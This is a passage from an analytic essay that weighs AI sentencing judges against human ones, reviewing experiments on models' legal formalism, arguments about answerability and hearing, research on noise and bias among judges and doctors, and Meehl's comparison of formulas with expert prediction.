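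Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and compared it with 31 of the judges. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, which was the reverse of the judges' results but similar to those of law students who had taken part in the same experiment. Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o act more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it outright to take sympathy into account. They report in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that it would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

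The second case concerned a car accident in which the court first had to decide which state's law applied. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide it. Some judges were told to imagine sitting in Wyoming, which follows a rule and applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others were told to imagine sitting in South Dakota, which follows a standard and applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The researchers also varied whether the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska and which party seemed more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges, and no evidence that sympathy did.

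In their follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5. It followed the law in 100% of its decisions, compared with 52% for the judges. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference could be due to chance. According to passages from the paper quoted on Hacker News, Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, although some other models did.

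Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. In a passage from their first paper that the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes, they write that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because human judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social results. They also reason that GPT-4o did worse than the judges, since it decided like students and few people think students judge better than professionals. Posner repeated the point in an April 2026 lecture, asking the audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*.

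This inference is weaker than it sounds. Experienced judges may be better than students overall and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's charm. Students may stick to the rules because examiners reward them for it, but that does not show that judges are wise to depart from them. The experiments give mixed support. In the war-crimes case, the judges responded to the individual, as equity requires, but to features that the researchers had chosen because they were irrelevant.

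The accident case is harder to describe as mercy, because sympathy made no difference. A 2021 draft by Klerman and Spamann reports that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap it. A judge who always did that would presumably have been right in about half the versions, close to the judges' actual score of 52%. They may have felt that an injured person should be fully compensated, which some people would admire. But in a later summary Spamann and Klerman add that judges who were supposed to apply the South Dakota standard tended to apply the older rule instead, which looks more like habit or misunderstanding. *Silicon Formalism* defines an "error" as any departure from the law, but acknowledges that under a standard a departure may be a proper use of discretion. One reader on Hacker News objected that federal judges usually leave such technical questions to their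 clerks, so the case may have tested them on work they rarely do.

One experiment was about whether to uphold a lower court's decision and the other was about whose law governed a claim for damages, so neither involved sentencing. In Smith's case, the law requires the sentencer to consider his stress and history, so even a strict rule-follower would have to consider them.

Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, tested models on sentencing. They gave models the evidence, statutes and comparable precedents from 128 real criminal cases. For each case, lawyers wrote up three judgments: the court's actual one, one that applied the statute rigidly whatever the circumstances, and one that rested on unsupported grounds. In about 94% of cases, the outcome from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was closest to the court's. In seven of the remaining eight cases, it was closest to the rigid judgment. The other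 commercial models also leaned towards rigidity when they missed, while smaller open-weight models more often relied on unsupported grounds.

The models therefore still seem to be rigid, but only in a small share of cases. However, the result may make the models look better than they are. GPT-5.6 gave exactly the court's sentence 85% of the time, which is surprisingly high if judges have much room to choose. Recordings of the cases were public, so some may have been in the model's training data, even though the researchers changed the names. The model also didn't have to find the relevant circumstances, because someone had already written them down.

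Details that arouse sympathy in people can also affect a model's output. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including versions of ChatGPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They were less prone than people to the halo effect, in which one good quality improves someone's standing in unrelated ways. But they were more prone to the "virtuous victim" effect, in which people are judged to have better characters because they have been wronged. A model's sentence might therefore be unaffected by Smith's charm but still be influenced by the teller's death in a way the law does not intend.

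### Reasons, and someone to answer for them

A judge who sends Smith to prison for twelve years has to say why. According to the argument from answerability, the judge owes him an explanation because Smith can understand and dispute reasons. The reasons must also belong to a person who acted on them, is open to criticism, and has to live with the decision if it was wrong. Software can write a judgment but cannot take responsibility for it, so if it sentenced Smith, he would have nobody to hold to account.

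The American law professor Eugene Volokh rejects most of this. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) proposes that we judge an AI judge by its opinions and ignore how it produced them. The program and, say, ten average judges would each write opinions in the same ten cases, and a panel of experts would rate how persuasive the opinions were without knowing who or what had written them. The program would pass if it did at least as well as the average judge. It would not have to match the best judges, because the courts it would serve are not staffed by them.

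Volokh imagines two programs. Judge Hal applies the rules of law step by step, while Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedent. Volokh would appoint Robby if its opinions persuaded a panel more often, even though it does not follow rules in any ordinary sense. He treats compassion the same way. The panel can rate the opinions for compassion, and if the machine's opinions rate highest, he would count its judgments as compassionate even though the machine itself is not.

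One objection is that a machine's stated reasons may not explain its decision. Posner counts this among the main obstacles to AI judges. Volokh agrees but says the same is true of people, since judges often cannot tell why they believed one witness over another. The war-crimes experiment supports him, because the judges discussed the precedent in their written reasons and never mentioned the defendants' characteristics. If Smith has a right to an honest account of the real reasons, human judges do not reliably provide it.

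This may also help to explain GPT-4o's behaviour. Posner argues that AI learns from the "official story" of law, meaning the reasoning judges publish. A model trained on opinions that never mention sympathy has little chance to learn how much it matters.

Volokh's test has a weakness when applied to sentencing. Persuasion is a good measure when one answer is better and the panel can recognise it. But a skilled writer could argue persuasively for giving Smith either six years or twelve. The panel would then be rating the prose, and a program built to win would learn to make any prison sentence sound thoughtful. Human judges can do this too, though most are not selected for it. Volokh also tests fact-finding separately, so the panel could not tell from an opinion whether its author had noticed that Smith was lying about his remorse.

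Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues against judging an AI system only by its output. The paper argues that a system that perfectly predicted how a good judge would rule would still rely on correlations in legal texts, such as patterns of syntax, which are no reason to punish anyone. Volokh would presumably answer that the firing of neurons is no reason to punish anyone either, and that we accept human judgments for their content. The disagreement is about whether a decision must come from an appreciation of the reasons for it, which a contest between written opinions cannot settle.

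Even if reasons are often rationalisations, it can matter that someone has to take responsibility for them. Posner said of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A judge who gives a bad reason has committed to it in public, and an appeal court can explain what is wrong with it. Daily Journal's *Algorithms and the persuadable judge* argues that appeal courts can correct a judge who abuses discretion, which constrains later judges, but that it is unclear what it would mean to review an algorithm's decision in this way.

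Accountability still seems possible when a machine decides the sentence. An appeal court could read the machine's opinion, reject its reasoning and order a change to the system, which would affect every later case. The minister or court official who adopted the system could answer for it in public. But nobody could answer for Smith's twelve-year sentence in particular unless a person had considered it. How much this matters depends partly on how far human judges actually answer for their decisions. Volokh observes that most judges decline to discuss past cases, and that a judge who wants to hide an insincere justification can do so by saying little outside court.

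### A listener who can be moved

Smith asked the court for a lighter sentence. According to the argument from hearing, this request must reach someone who can grant it because of what Smith says. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, whom Chen and colleagues quote, thought that adjudication differs from other ways of settling disputes because the affected person takes part by presenting evidence and reasoned argument. In his view, if that participation becomes meaningless, the process is no longer really adjudication. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher they quote, adds that a hearing respects people by treating them as having a view of their own on how the law applies to them.

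Neither of these claims is about machines. The *Daily Journal* column supplies the missing premise: "Algorithms might persuade, but only humans can be persuaded." Whether that is true depends on what "persuaded" means. If it means that good arguments change the outcome, a fixed formula can't be persuaded, because it has no input for an argument its designers did not expect. A language model can be, and one could check by running Smith's case with and without his plea. If it means having the experience of changing one's mind, a machine may well be unable to do that, but it is then less clear why Smith has a right to a judge who has that experience. Some human judges would not have it either, because they would have decided on the sentence before Smith spoke.

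A defender could say that Smith wants recognition from another member of the community he has wronged, as well as a change in his sentence. This is a constitutive claim, like the claim that care requires someone's attention, and it would hold even if Smith could not tell the difference. Many critics of AI judges instead make claims about how people feel, which researchers can test. The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges cannot reproduce the feeling of having someone listen to your argument. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports that Sumption, a retired British Supreme Court justice, thinks people will be less willing to accept a decision against them if it seems to come from a machine.

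Chen and colleagues ran an experiment in September 2020 with 1,710 people, sampled to represent the American population. Each read one story about John Smith, who sought a refund for a camera, bail on a drug charge or a lighter sentence for a bank robbery. He lost in every version. The decision-maker was either an experienced human or an algorithm, and the story described both as highly competent. Smith had a hearing in only some versions. When an algorithm decided, the hearing consisted of Smith speaking to a computer that transcribed his words and allowed the algorithm to assess his credibility and emotions. The decision was either easy to trace, through a flowchart that showed how much each factor counted, or too complex to explain simply.

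Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. On average they rated it 0.47 points lower when an algorithm decided. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 points and a traceable decision by 0.31. If these effects simply add up, an algorithm that offers both would seem slightly fairer than a human who offers neither, but less fair than a human who offers both. The gap between human and algorithm was not significantly larger for the prison sentence than for the camera, which is surprising if people think punishment especially needs a human.

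Sumption therefore seems right that people accept a machine's adverse decisions less readily, but the difference was modest. The results count against the claim that a hearing before a machine feels pointless, since hearings improved the ratings of algorithms as well as humans. An exploratory analysis by Chen and colleagues suggested that people preferred human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough. Beliefs about whether Smith had a voice, or whether the judge understood him, explained less of the preference. People who object to machines on grounds of accuracy might change their minds if a machine proved more accurate.

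The participants, however, only read that a computer had assessed someone else's emotions, which is not much like having it assess their own. Neither a modern language model nor a human judge can usually provide such a flowchart, so a court that used a language model might not get the benefit of a traceable decision.

Other studies disagree about how people see AI judges. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an American study by Kim and Peng that found a general aversion to AI judges but more approval among racial and ethnic minorities. One possible reason is that people who expect less mercy from human judges have less to lose by replacing them. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* cites a survey of 958 Dutch people who rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters. According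 to *Algorithms in the court*, some researchers find that people see algorithms as less fair because they lack intuition, while others find that perceived fairness depends on the task.

None of these results can refute Fuller or Waldron, whose claims are about what a hearing is and what it expresses. A court could make defendants feel heard without hearing them, for example by having an actor nod at them while a formula set the sentence. Even if the public came to prefer machines, that would not show that Smith had received what he was due.

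### Doubt and reluctance

Sonali Chakravarti, who studies juries at Wesleyan University, argued in 2026 that difficulty is part of judging guilt. Jurors must face the possibility of inflicting pain on an innocent person. They imagine themselves in the defendant's place and think about what the verdict will do to the victim and others. In her view, an AI system can measure the amount of uncertainty, but jurors must also consider its kind, and whether it calls for more discussion or means that the evidence is too weak. By reaching a verdict this way, jurors show that they are willing to be accountable for a punishment.

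Chakravarti draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traces "reasonable doubt" to the Middle Ages. Christian jurors were afraid to judge and punish because they thought both tasks belonged to God. By the 1700s courts had adopted the phrase, which allowed for this hesitation and let jurors convict without claiming to be infallible.

The argument is about guilt, and Smith has pleaded guilty. But it can extend to his sentence, because a judge choosing between five years and fifteen also has to do something terrible to someone on uncertain grounds. On that extended view, a society should not be able to imprison people without anyone finding it hard.

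Reluctance may improve a judge's decisions. A judge who dreads being wrong might read the file again, or notice that the case for a long sentence depends on one doubtful report. An anxious judge might also put off the decision, or copy whatever the last judge did. Whether unease leads to better decisions is an open question, and Chakravarti offers no evidence that it does. Even if it does, a designer could make a machine cautious too, by having it demand stronger evidence for harsher sentences or pass doubtful cases to a panel.

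Whitman's history also partly undermines the argument. He suggests that requiring a unanimous verdict gave jurors "moral comfort" because twelve people could share the responsibility. On this account, courts designed some of their procedures to lighten the burden. Handing the decision to a machine would lighten it much further, and anyone who objects to that has to say how much of the burden a person must keep. One answer is that a juror with a twelfth of the responsibility still has a real share, while a judge who leaves Smith's sentence to software may feel none.

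Some also hold that feeling the weight of the decision has value even when it doesn't change the sentence, because taking years from a person's life without hesitation fails to treat that life as important. Many people share this intuition and would think worse of a judge who passed sentence cheerfully. But human courts would also struggle to meet this standard. A judge working through a long list of guilty pleas may feel very little by the time Smith's case comes up, and nobody would overturn Smith's sentence for that reason.

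## How far judges and doctors disagree, and with what bias

A defendant's sentence depends partly on which judge he gets. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call this kind of unwanted variation noise and argue that it is unfair and costly. They found it among judges, doctors and food inspectors.

The unfairness of noise is easiest to see in court. In an interview with the University of Chicago, Sunstein compares a noisy court to a lottery in which the prize is a lenient judge. Noise does harm because errors do not cancel out. Sunstein and his two co-authors asked underwriters at an insurance company to price the same customers, and their premiums typically differed by 55%, about five times as much as most executives expected. The company loses customers when premiums are too high and money when they are too low, even if its average price is right. Similarly, a man who serves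 four years too many is not helped when another man serves four years too few.

Noise differs from bias, which is error that leans in one direction. Econlib's review of the book gives the example of a lender that approves the right proportion of loans, and so has no bias towards rejection, but still turns down some good applicants and accepts some bad ones.

### Harsh judges, different priorities and bad days

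Kahneman and his co-authors divide noise by source. Level noise is a difference in overall severity, as when one judge gives longer sentences than another to nearly everybody. Pattern noise is a difference in how people react to particular kinds of case. Two judges may have the same average sentence even though one is hard on robbers and soft on fraudsters and the other does the reverse. Occasion noise is variation within one person. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

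*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) analysed the sentences that 208 American federal judges gave to the same 16 invented offenders, half bank robbers and half fraudsters. Differences between the cases accounted for 45% of the variation in prison terms, and differences in the judges' overall severity for 21%. The other 34% came from combinations of factors, mostly because judges reacted differently to the same feature of a case. They differed most over the type of crime, as some thought robbery far worse than fraud and others did not. Each judge sentenced each offender only once, so the study could not separate occasion noise, the variation in one judge's sentences for the same case, from the rest.

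According to Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book *Noise*, the sentences given by two judges picked at random differed by about three and a half years, when the average sentence was seven years. The U.S. Sentencing Commission describes an earlier experiment that used reports based largely on 20 real cases, in which the harshest and most lenient sentences for one offender were more than 17 years apart. A few judges in that experiment were always severe or always lenient, while others were easy on drug traffickers and hard on white-collar offenders, or the other way round.

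Studies of real sentences give smaller figures. Anderson, Kling and Stith found that just before federal sentencing guidelines took effect, the average sentences of two typical judges with comparable caseloads differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. But comparing averages detects only level noise, the differences in judges' overall severity. It can miss a judge who is harsh on robbers and lenient on fraudsters, because the two tendencies can offset each other in the average.

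Another objection is that judges in experiments have no reason to try hard. The criminologist Andrzej Uhl calls their answers "cheap talk". According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, Uhl and Justin Pickett avoided this problem in a 2025 paper by using Poland's judicial exam. Several hundred candidates spend six hours on a detailed case file, and their careers depend on the result. For one offender, 54% of candidates chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. In a theft case, some would have dropped the proceedings or imposed a fine equal to the price of six Big Macs, while others would have sent the thief to prison for four months.

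These candidates were not yet experienced judges, and might have converged after a few years among colleagues. Uhl doubts that this happens automatically, because a judge can be the harshest in the district without knowing it. Everyone in the exam had the same file, so the variation can't be explained by some candidates seeing facts that others had not.

### The error equation

The case for reducing noise rests partly on an equation. Let *s* be one judge's sentence, *m* the average of all the judges' sentences and *t* the correct sentence. A judge's error is

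*s* − *t* = (*s* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*).

Square both sides and average over the judges. The deviations from *m* average zero, so the cross term disappears and leaves

mean squared error = noise² + bias².

Bias is the average sentence minus the correct sentence, *m* − *t*. Noise is the standard deviation of the sentences, which measures their spread around the average.

Suppose the correct sentence for Smith is eight years, and four judges would give him six, eight, ten and twelve. Their average is nine.

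| Sentence (years) | Error | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2 | 4 | 9 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 16 | 9 |
| Mean | 1 | 6 | 5 |

The bias is one year and the noise squared is 5, so the mean squared error is 1² + 5 = 6. If every judge shortened the sentence by a year, the bias would vanish but the mean squared error would still be 5. If they all agreed on nine years instead, it would fall to 1, although the one judge who had been right would now be wrong. Agreement reduces the mean squared error so much because squaring gives large errors more weight, so the twelve-year sentence counts four times as much as the ten-year one.

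Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021), a review of the book, argues that agreement can be dangerous when errors in one direction do more harm. Engineers who underestimate how much weight a lift can carry waste money, while those who overestimate it may kill people. But agreement can still reduce harm when errors are unequal in this way. Suppose the harm of a sentence is the square of its error in years, tripled if the sentence is too long. The four judges' average harm is then 16, and agreement on nine years would reduce it to 3. The objection holds when harm depends on exceeding a threshold. If every sentence above eight years were equally unjust, the four judges would wrong Smith half the time, while judges who had agreed on nine would wrong him every time.

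A more serious difficulty is that there may be no correct sentence. *Noise* concedes that the equation does not apply to "evaluative judgments", which have no true value to measure from, and Prospect points out that sentencing looks like such a judgement. Over much of the range from five to fifteen years, the law does not settle what Smith should get. One can still calculate the spread, because it is measured from the judges' average, but one cannot call it error without *t*.

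There are two reasons to reduce noise even if no single prison term is correct. The first is that some terms are still wrong. If anything from seven to ten years is defensible, judges who give eight or ten are within their discretion, but those who give six or twelve are not. The second is that similar defendants are treated unequally. If Smith gets twelve years and a man with the same history who committed the same crime gets six in the courtroom next door, Smith can object that nothing about him explains the difference.

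Equal treatment is not enough either, since a court could treat both men equally by giving each of them fifteen. Under Harris County's old schedule, bail for a misdemeanour started at $500 and rose in steps of $500 depending on the charge and the person's record. Hearings typically lasted a minute or two, and magistrates nearly always followed the schedule. Their decisions probably contained very little noise, but most of the people who came before them could not pay.

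### Twenty-one magistrates in Harris County

The reform that replaced the schedule gave magistrates more discretion. Manchanda and colleagues examined how 21 magistrates used it in 22,361 cases from 2020 to the start of 2025. Most people arrested for misdemeanours in the county go home without a hearing. Those who get one belong to six groups, including people accused of domestic violence, repeat drink-drivers and people charged with a new offence while awaiting trial for another.

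For each magistrate, the researchers used software to find all the short decision trees that predicted that magistrate's rulings almost as well as the best tree. Each tree was a series of up to five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant was under 25 or had an earlier warrant. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of rulings matched none of these trees' predictions. In a sample of 100 such rulings, the researchers traced the mismatches to form errors and missing information. On one form, for example, the magistrate had ticked the boxes for both kinds of bond.

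The researchers then removed the rulings that no tree could predict and fitted one tree to the rest. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, it matched at least 85% of the remaining rulings. That figure overstates the trees' accuracy because it leaves out the unpredictable rulings. With those included, the best tree for each magistrate was right between about 60% and 99% of the time. Even so, a short list of questions seems to reproduce most of the magistrates' decisions in most cases.

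However, the factors that predicted rulings differed between magistrates. Age helped to predict every magistrate's rulings, and the number of earlier warrants was important for 19 of them, but one magistrate's rulings also depended heavily on whether the defendant was homeless or a woman. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the decision trees fitted to the rulings of Judge 4 and Judge 9 gave opposite answers in 94% of cases. The magistrates never ruled on the same case, so this figure measures disagreement between the trees rather than between actual rulings.

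For a more direct comparison, Manchanda and colleagues matched a magistrate's ruling with two similar cases, one decided by the same magistrate and one by another. They repeated this about 1,000 times for each pair of magistrates. The outcomes agreed about 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both cases and about 55% of the time when different magistrates did.

Manchanda and colleagues describe 55% agreement as close to random guessing, but guessing might not produce 50%. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases. Two magistrates who refused at that rate regardless of the facts would agree in 0.825² + 0.175², or about 71%, of cases. Agreement of only 55% therefore suggests that magistrates differ a good deal in how often they refuse, or that the matched cases had a different mix of outcomes from the full set. The gap between 76% and 55% is more informative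 than either number alone, because both come from the same matched cases.

Part of the gap may come from differences in the cases. A program that predicted the magistrate from the facts of the case was right about 13% of the time, compared with 5% by chance, so some magistrates were seeing somewhat different defendants. Cases that look similar in the data can also differ in ways that weren't recorded, so the 24% rate at which magistrates departed from their own earlier rulings probably overstates occasion noise.

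The gap is harder to explain as sensitivity to the individual, because the analysis had already excluded rulings that appeared to depend on private information, and magistrates still disagreed about the rest. They seem to have weighed much the same recorded facts differently. A young man accused of hitting a relative may go home or stay in jail depending on which magistrate is on duty, and he cannot learn from the hearing that this was the reason.

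### The hungry judge

The best-known evidence of occasion noise in court comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) found that prisoners won about 65% of rulings at the start of a session, almost none just before a meal break, and about 65% again after it. The paper suggested that tired judges fall back on the easiest option, which is to keep the prisoner in prison.

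Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied within months that the order of cases was not random. They had learned from lawyers and a judge that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session. Such prisoners lose more often whatever the time of day. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern persisted when they accounted for legal representation.

Andreas Glöckner (2016) raised a different problem, which would arise even if judges never got tired. Favourable rulings take longer than refusals. Suppose a refusal takes five minutes and a grant takes seven, and the judge can roughly tell from the file which is likely. With six minutes left before lunch, the judge will start a case that looks like a refusal but leave a likely grant until afterwards. The last rulings before the break will nearly all be refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that such planning could produce at least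 part of the pattern.

The psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that the reported effect of hunger on judges is too large to be plausible. It would be larger than almost any other effect psychologists have measured, and people would notice such a strong effect disrupting workplaces before lunch. Plonsky and colleagues (2023) found the opposite pattern in some legal decisions, which became more lenient as a session went on.

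The original study is weak evidence that hunger keeps people in prison, and the legal scholar Konstantin Chatziathanasiou has warned against using it to justify AI in courts. Judges may well have bad days, but the case for reducing noise depends little on this example, because the large differences in the sentencing experiments and in Harris County were between different decision-makers.

### Disagreement among doctors

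Medicine more often has a correct answer against which to measure error. Kahneman and his co-authors describe research on mammograms in which some radiologists missed no cancers and others missed about half. The share of healthy women wrongly flagged ranged from 1% to 64%, depending on the radiologist. A later biopsy can show who was right, so the error equation applies with little philosophical difficulty.

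Some of that spread may come from different thresholds for acting rather than from lack of skill. A radiologist who recalls every woman with a faint shadow will miss few cancers but frighten many healthy women. Two radiologists can therefore see the same shadow and disagree about whether to act on it, just as two magistrates can agree that a defendant has a 35% risk of reoffending and disagree about bail. A hospital could reduce this part of the noise by setting one threshold, but somebody would have to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer.

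Prospect cites a study in which two psychiatrists independently assessed 426 hospital patients and agreed on the diagnosis only half the time. If the diagnostic categories correspond to real and distinct illnesses, at least one psychiatrist must have been wrong about many of these patients. If they don't, getting psychiatrists to agree would make their records more consistent but might not help patients. Prospect adds that agreement would harm patients if everyone agreed on the wrong answer.

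Doctors' decisions also vary over the course of a day. *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics* (Linder et al., 2014) examined more than 21,000 visits for coughs, colds and similar infections. The odds that a clinician prescribed an antibiotic were about 26% higher in the fourth hour of a session than in the first. This effect is much smaller than the one in the parole study, which makes it easier to believe. Patients were not randomly assigned to time slots, but there is no obvious reason why those who come at noon should need antibiotics more than those who come at nine.

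### Race and sex

The error equation can hide discrimination. Suppose judges are a year too harsh on Black defendants and a year too lenient on an equal number of white ones. The average error across all defendants is zero, so the equation gives a bias of zero and counts the whole difference as noise. Finding the bias requires calculating the average error separately for each group. Noise makes the bias harder to find, because a Black defendant's long sentence can always be attributed to a tough judge. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology lists the ways noise and bias may hide each other as a subject for further research.

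In Harris County, whether the defendant was Black ranked among the 15 most useful facts for predicting the rulings of 12 of the 21 magistrates. Manchanda and colleagues present this as a sign of possible bias, but race may stand in for something that the magistrate knew and the data did not contain. American courts release a smaller share of Black defendants than of white ones, but this is also weak evidence of bias. The two groups might differ in how many would miss court or commit an offence, and nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

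Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) found a way round this in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*. New York City assigns bail cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. The most lenient judges release nearly everyone, so what their defendants do after release is a good guide to what all defendants would do if released. The researchers used this to estimate the average risk in each racial group, and used that estimate to compare equally risky Black and white defendants. About two-thirds of the gap in release rates remained. They found evidence that judges were both prejudiced and using race as a rough guide to risk.

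The comparison is easier in medicine, because researchers can show doctors patients who differ only in race or sex. Schulman and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, played 720 doctors recordings of actors who described chest pain from a script. Doctors referred 90.6% of white men, white women and Black men for catheterization, but only 78.8% of Black women. Newspapers reported that doctors were 40% less likely to refer women and Black patients. They had misread an odds ratio and missed that only Black women were referred less often.

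Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Racial Bias in Pain Assessment and Treatment Recommendations*, found that about half of the white medical students and junior doctors in their study believed at least one false claim about biology, such as that Black people have thicker skin. Those who held such beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower than a white patient's and recommended less suitable treatment, so these beliefs may be one cause of unequal treatment. The patients were invented, so the study does not show how often this happens on a ward. But Neprash and colleagues found that doctors give Black patients shorter visits, and the two findings together make it hard to believe that doctors use their discretion only to respond to what each patient needs.

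### Whether some of the variation is legitimate

Defenders of discretion can accept most of these numbers but deny that they measure a fault. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* points out that a difference between judges is not necessarily unwarranted, since just sentencing requires a judge to consider everything about the case. This reply has two versions, one about facts and one about values.

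Some judges who seem inconsistent are responding to facts that researchers cannot see, as in the Harris County rulings that depended on how badly someone had hurt a relative. This is a good reason to keep a person who can correct the record. Manchanda and colleagues, who do not want to replace magistrates, make the same argument. But unseen facts cannot explain the disagreement over the Polish exam or the 16 invented offenders, because everyone had the same facts in both.

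Deciding which unrecorded facts should count is also difficult. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse as an example of useful private information and demeanour as an example of noise, but a judge usually has to infer remorse from demeanour. A defendant who weeps may be sorry or frightened, and one who stares at the floor may be indifferent or ashamed, so the same behaviour can give a judge useful information or noise.

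The version about values has more support. Clancy and colleagues asked judges what they had hoped to achieve with some of their sentences. One invented offender was a young man with no record who had followed others into a bank robbery in which someone was badly hurt. Of the judges asked about him, 39% mainly wanted to deter other people, 25% wanted to rehabilitate him, 18% wanted to deter him from doing it again, 10% thought he deserved punishment and 8% wanted to keep him off the streets. Sentences were longest from the judges who wanted him off the streets and shortest from those who wanted to rehabilitate him. The judges named their aims only after choosing a sentence, so some may have been rationalising. Still, all these aims are respectable, and the law had not ranked them.

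Judges also disagreed about how severe a given punishment was. Two judges who thought a crime equally serious might still give different sentences, because one saw two years of supervision as a heavy punishment and the other saw it as almost none. In a smaller group of 116 judges, their attitudes, politics and region together explained about 40% of the differences in their average prison terms. Judges who called themselves liberal gave shorter terms, and southern judges gave longer ones.

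So much of the variation in sentencing probably comes from reasonable disagreement about what punishment is for. This makes the judges less blameworthy, but I don't think it answers Smith.

A defendant's sentence depends on his judge's philosophy of punishment, which he gets by chance and which neither he nor the voters chose. A legislature or a panel of judges could settle the aims of punishment once and leave individual judges to apply them. The strongest argument against this is that they might choose the wrong aims. Every court would then repeat the mistake, and there would be no dissenting sentences to compare it with.

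The argument from values works differently in medicine, because the values that should count are the patient's. Helen, who drives a van and fears an episode of low blood sugar, should get milder treatment than Ruth, and a clinic would be wrong to treat them identically for the sake of consistency. But Helen should get the same treatment whichever doctor she sees. If one doctor intensifies her insulin and another leaves it alone because the doctors feel differently about the risk, the variation reflects their values rather than hers.

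## When a formula predicts better than an expert

A formula gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, which removes the kind of disagreement found among magistrates and radiologists, though it could still be consistently wrong. Researchers have compared the forecasts of formulas and experts for about a century, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. But the result depends heavily on the conditions of the comparison.

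### Meehl's question

The American psychologist Paul Meehl set out those conditions in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He considered predictions such as whether a prisoner will break parole, or whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide unless a hospital admits them. He asked whether an experienced clinician makes these predictions more accurately than a formula based on how often the outcome occurred among similar people in the past. He limited the comparison to cases with only a few possible outcomes, such as "reoffends" or "does not". The clinician and the formula must have the same information, which can include interview notes if somebody has put them into a form the formula can use. Both are scored on their average accuracy over many cases. Meehl thought that open-ended questions, such as what is troubling a patient, still needed a clinician.

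Many clinicians objected that every patient is unique. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that any particular one has an 80% chance of doing so, because someone who knew all the causes could say whether he will. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill replied that if patients were really unique, doctors could not learn from experience either, since a doctor who prefers one treatment also relies on what happened to earlier patients. Meehl's view ended up closer to Hill's.

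*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the oldest study that Meehl found, which dates from the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about Illinois prisoners, such as their age and whether they had ever held a job, and gave each man one point for every fact in his favour. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess then tested the method against two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. Predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 85% and 80% of the time for the psychiatrists and 86% for the points. Predictions of a violation were right 30% and 51% of the time for the psychiatrists and 51% for the points. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the points produced a forecast for everyone.

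Later reviews found much the same. Grove and colleagues (2000) collected 136 comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine. The formula was more accurate by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, and the two were within about five points in 48%. Clinicians were clearly better in less than 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found that, of 48 comparisons, 52% favoured the formula, 38% were close and 10% favoured the clinician.

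Formulas usually outperform experts by a small margin. The blog Conversable Economist quotes Sunstein's figures for the median study, in which formulas were right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%. Five more correct answers per hundred would matter a lot to a large hospital, but the formulas were still wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

### Why the outcome rate is the best forecast

Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition once everyone accepts Meehl's conditions. The proof is short. Suppose a court wants to forecast which of *N* defendants will miss a court date. Let *y* be 1 for a defendant who misses it and 0 for one who appears. A forecaster gives each defendant a number *p*, and a scoring rule *S*(*p*, *y*) measures how bad that forecast was. The forecaster wants the lowest possible average,

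(1/*N*) × Σ *S*(*p*, *y*).

The forecaster knows only the recorded facts, *x*, so two defendants with the same *x* must get the same forecast. We can therefore sort the defendants into groups that share the same *x*. Let *q* be the share of one group who miss court. Everyone in the group has the same forecast *p*, so the group's average score is

*q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0).

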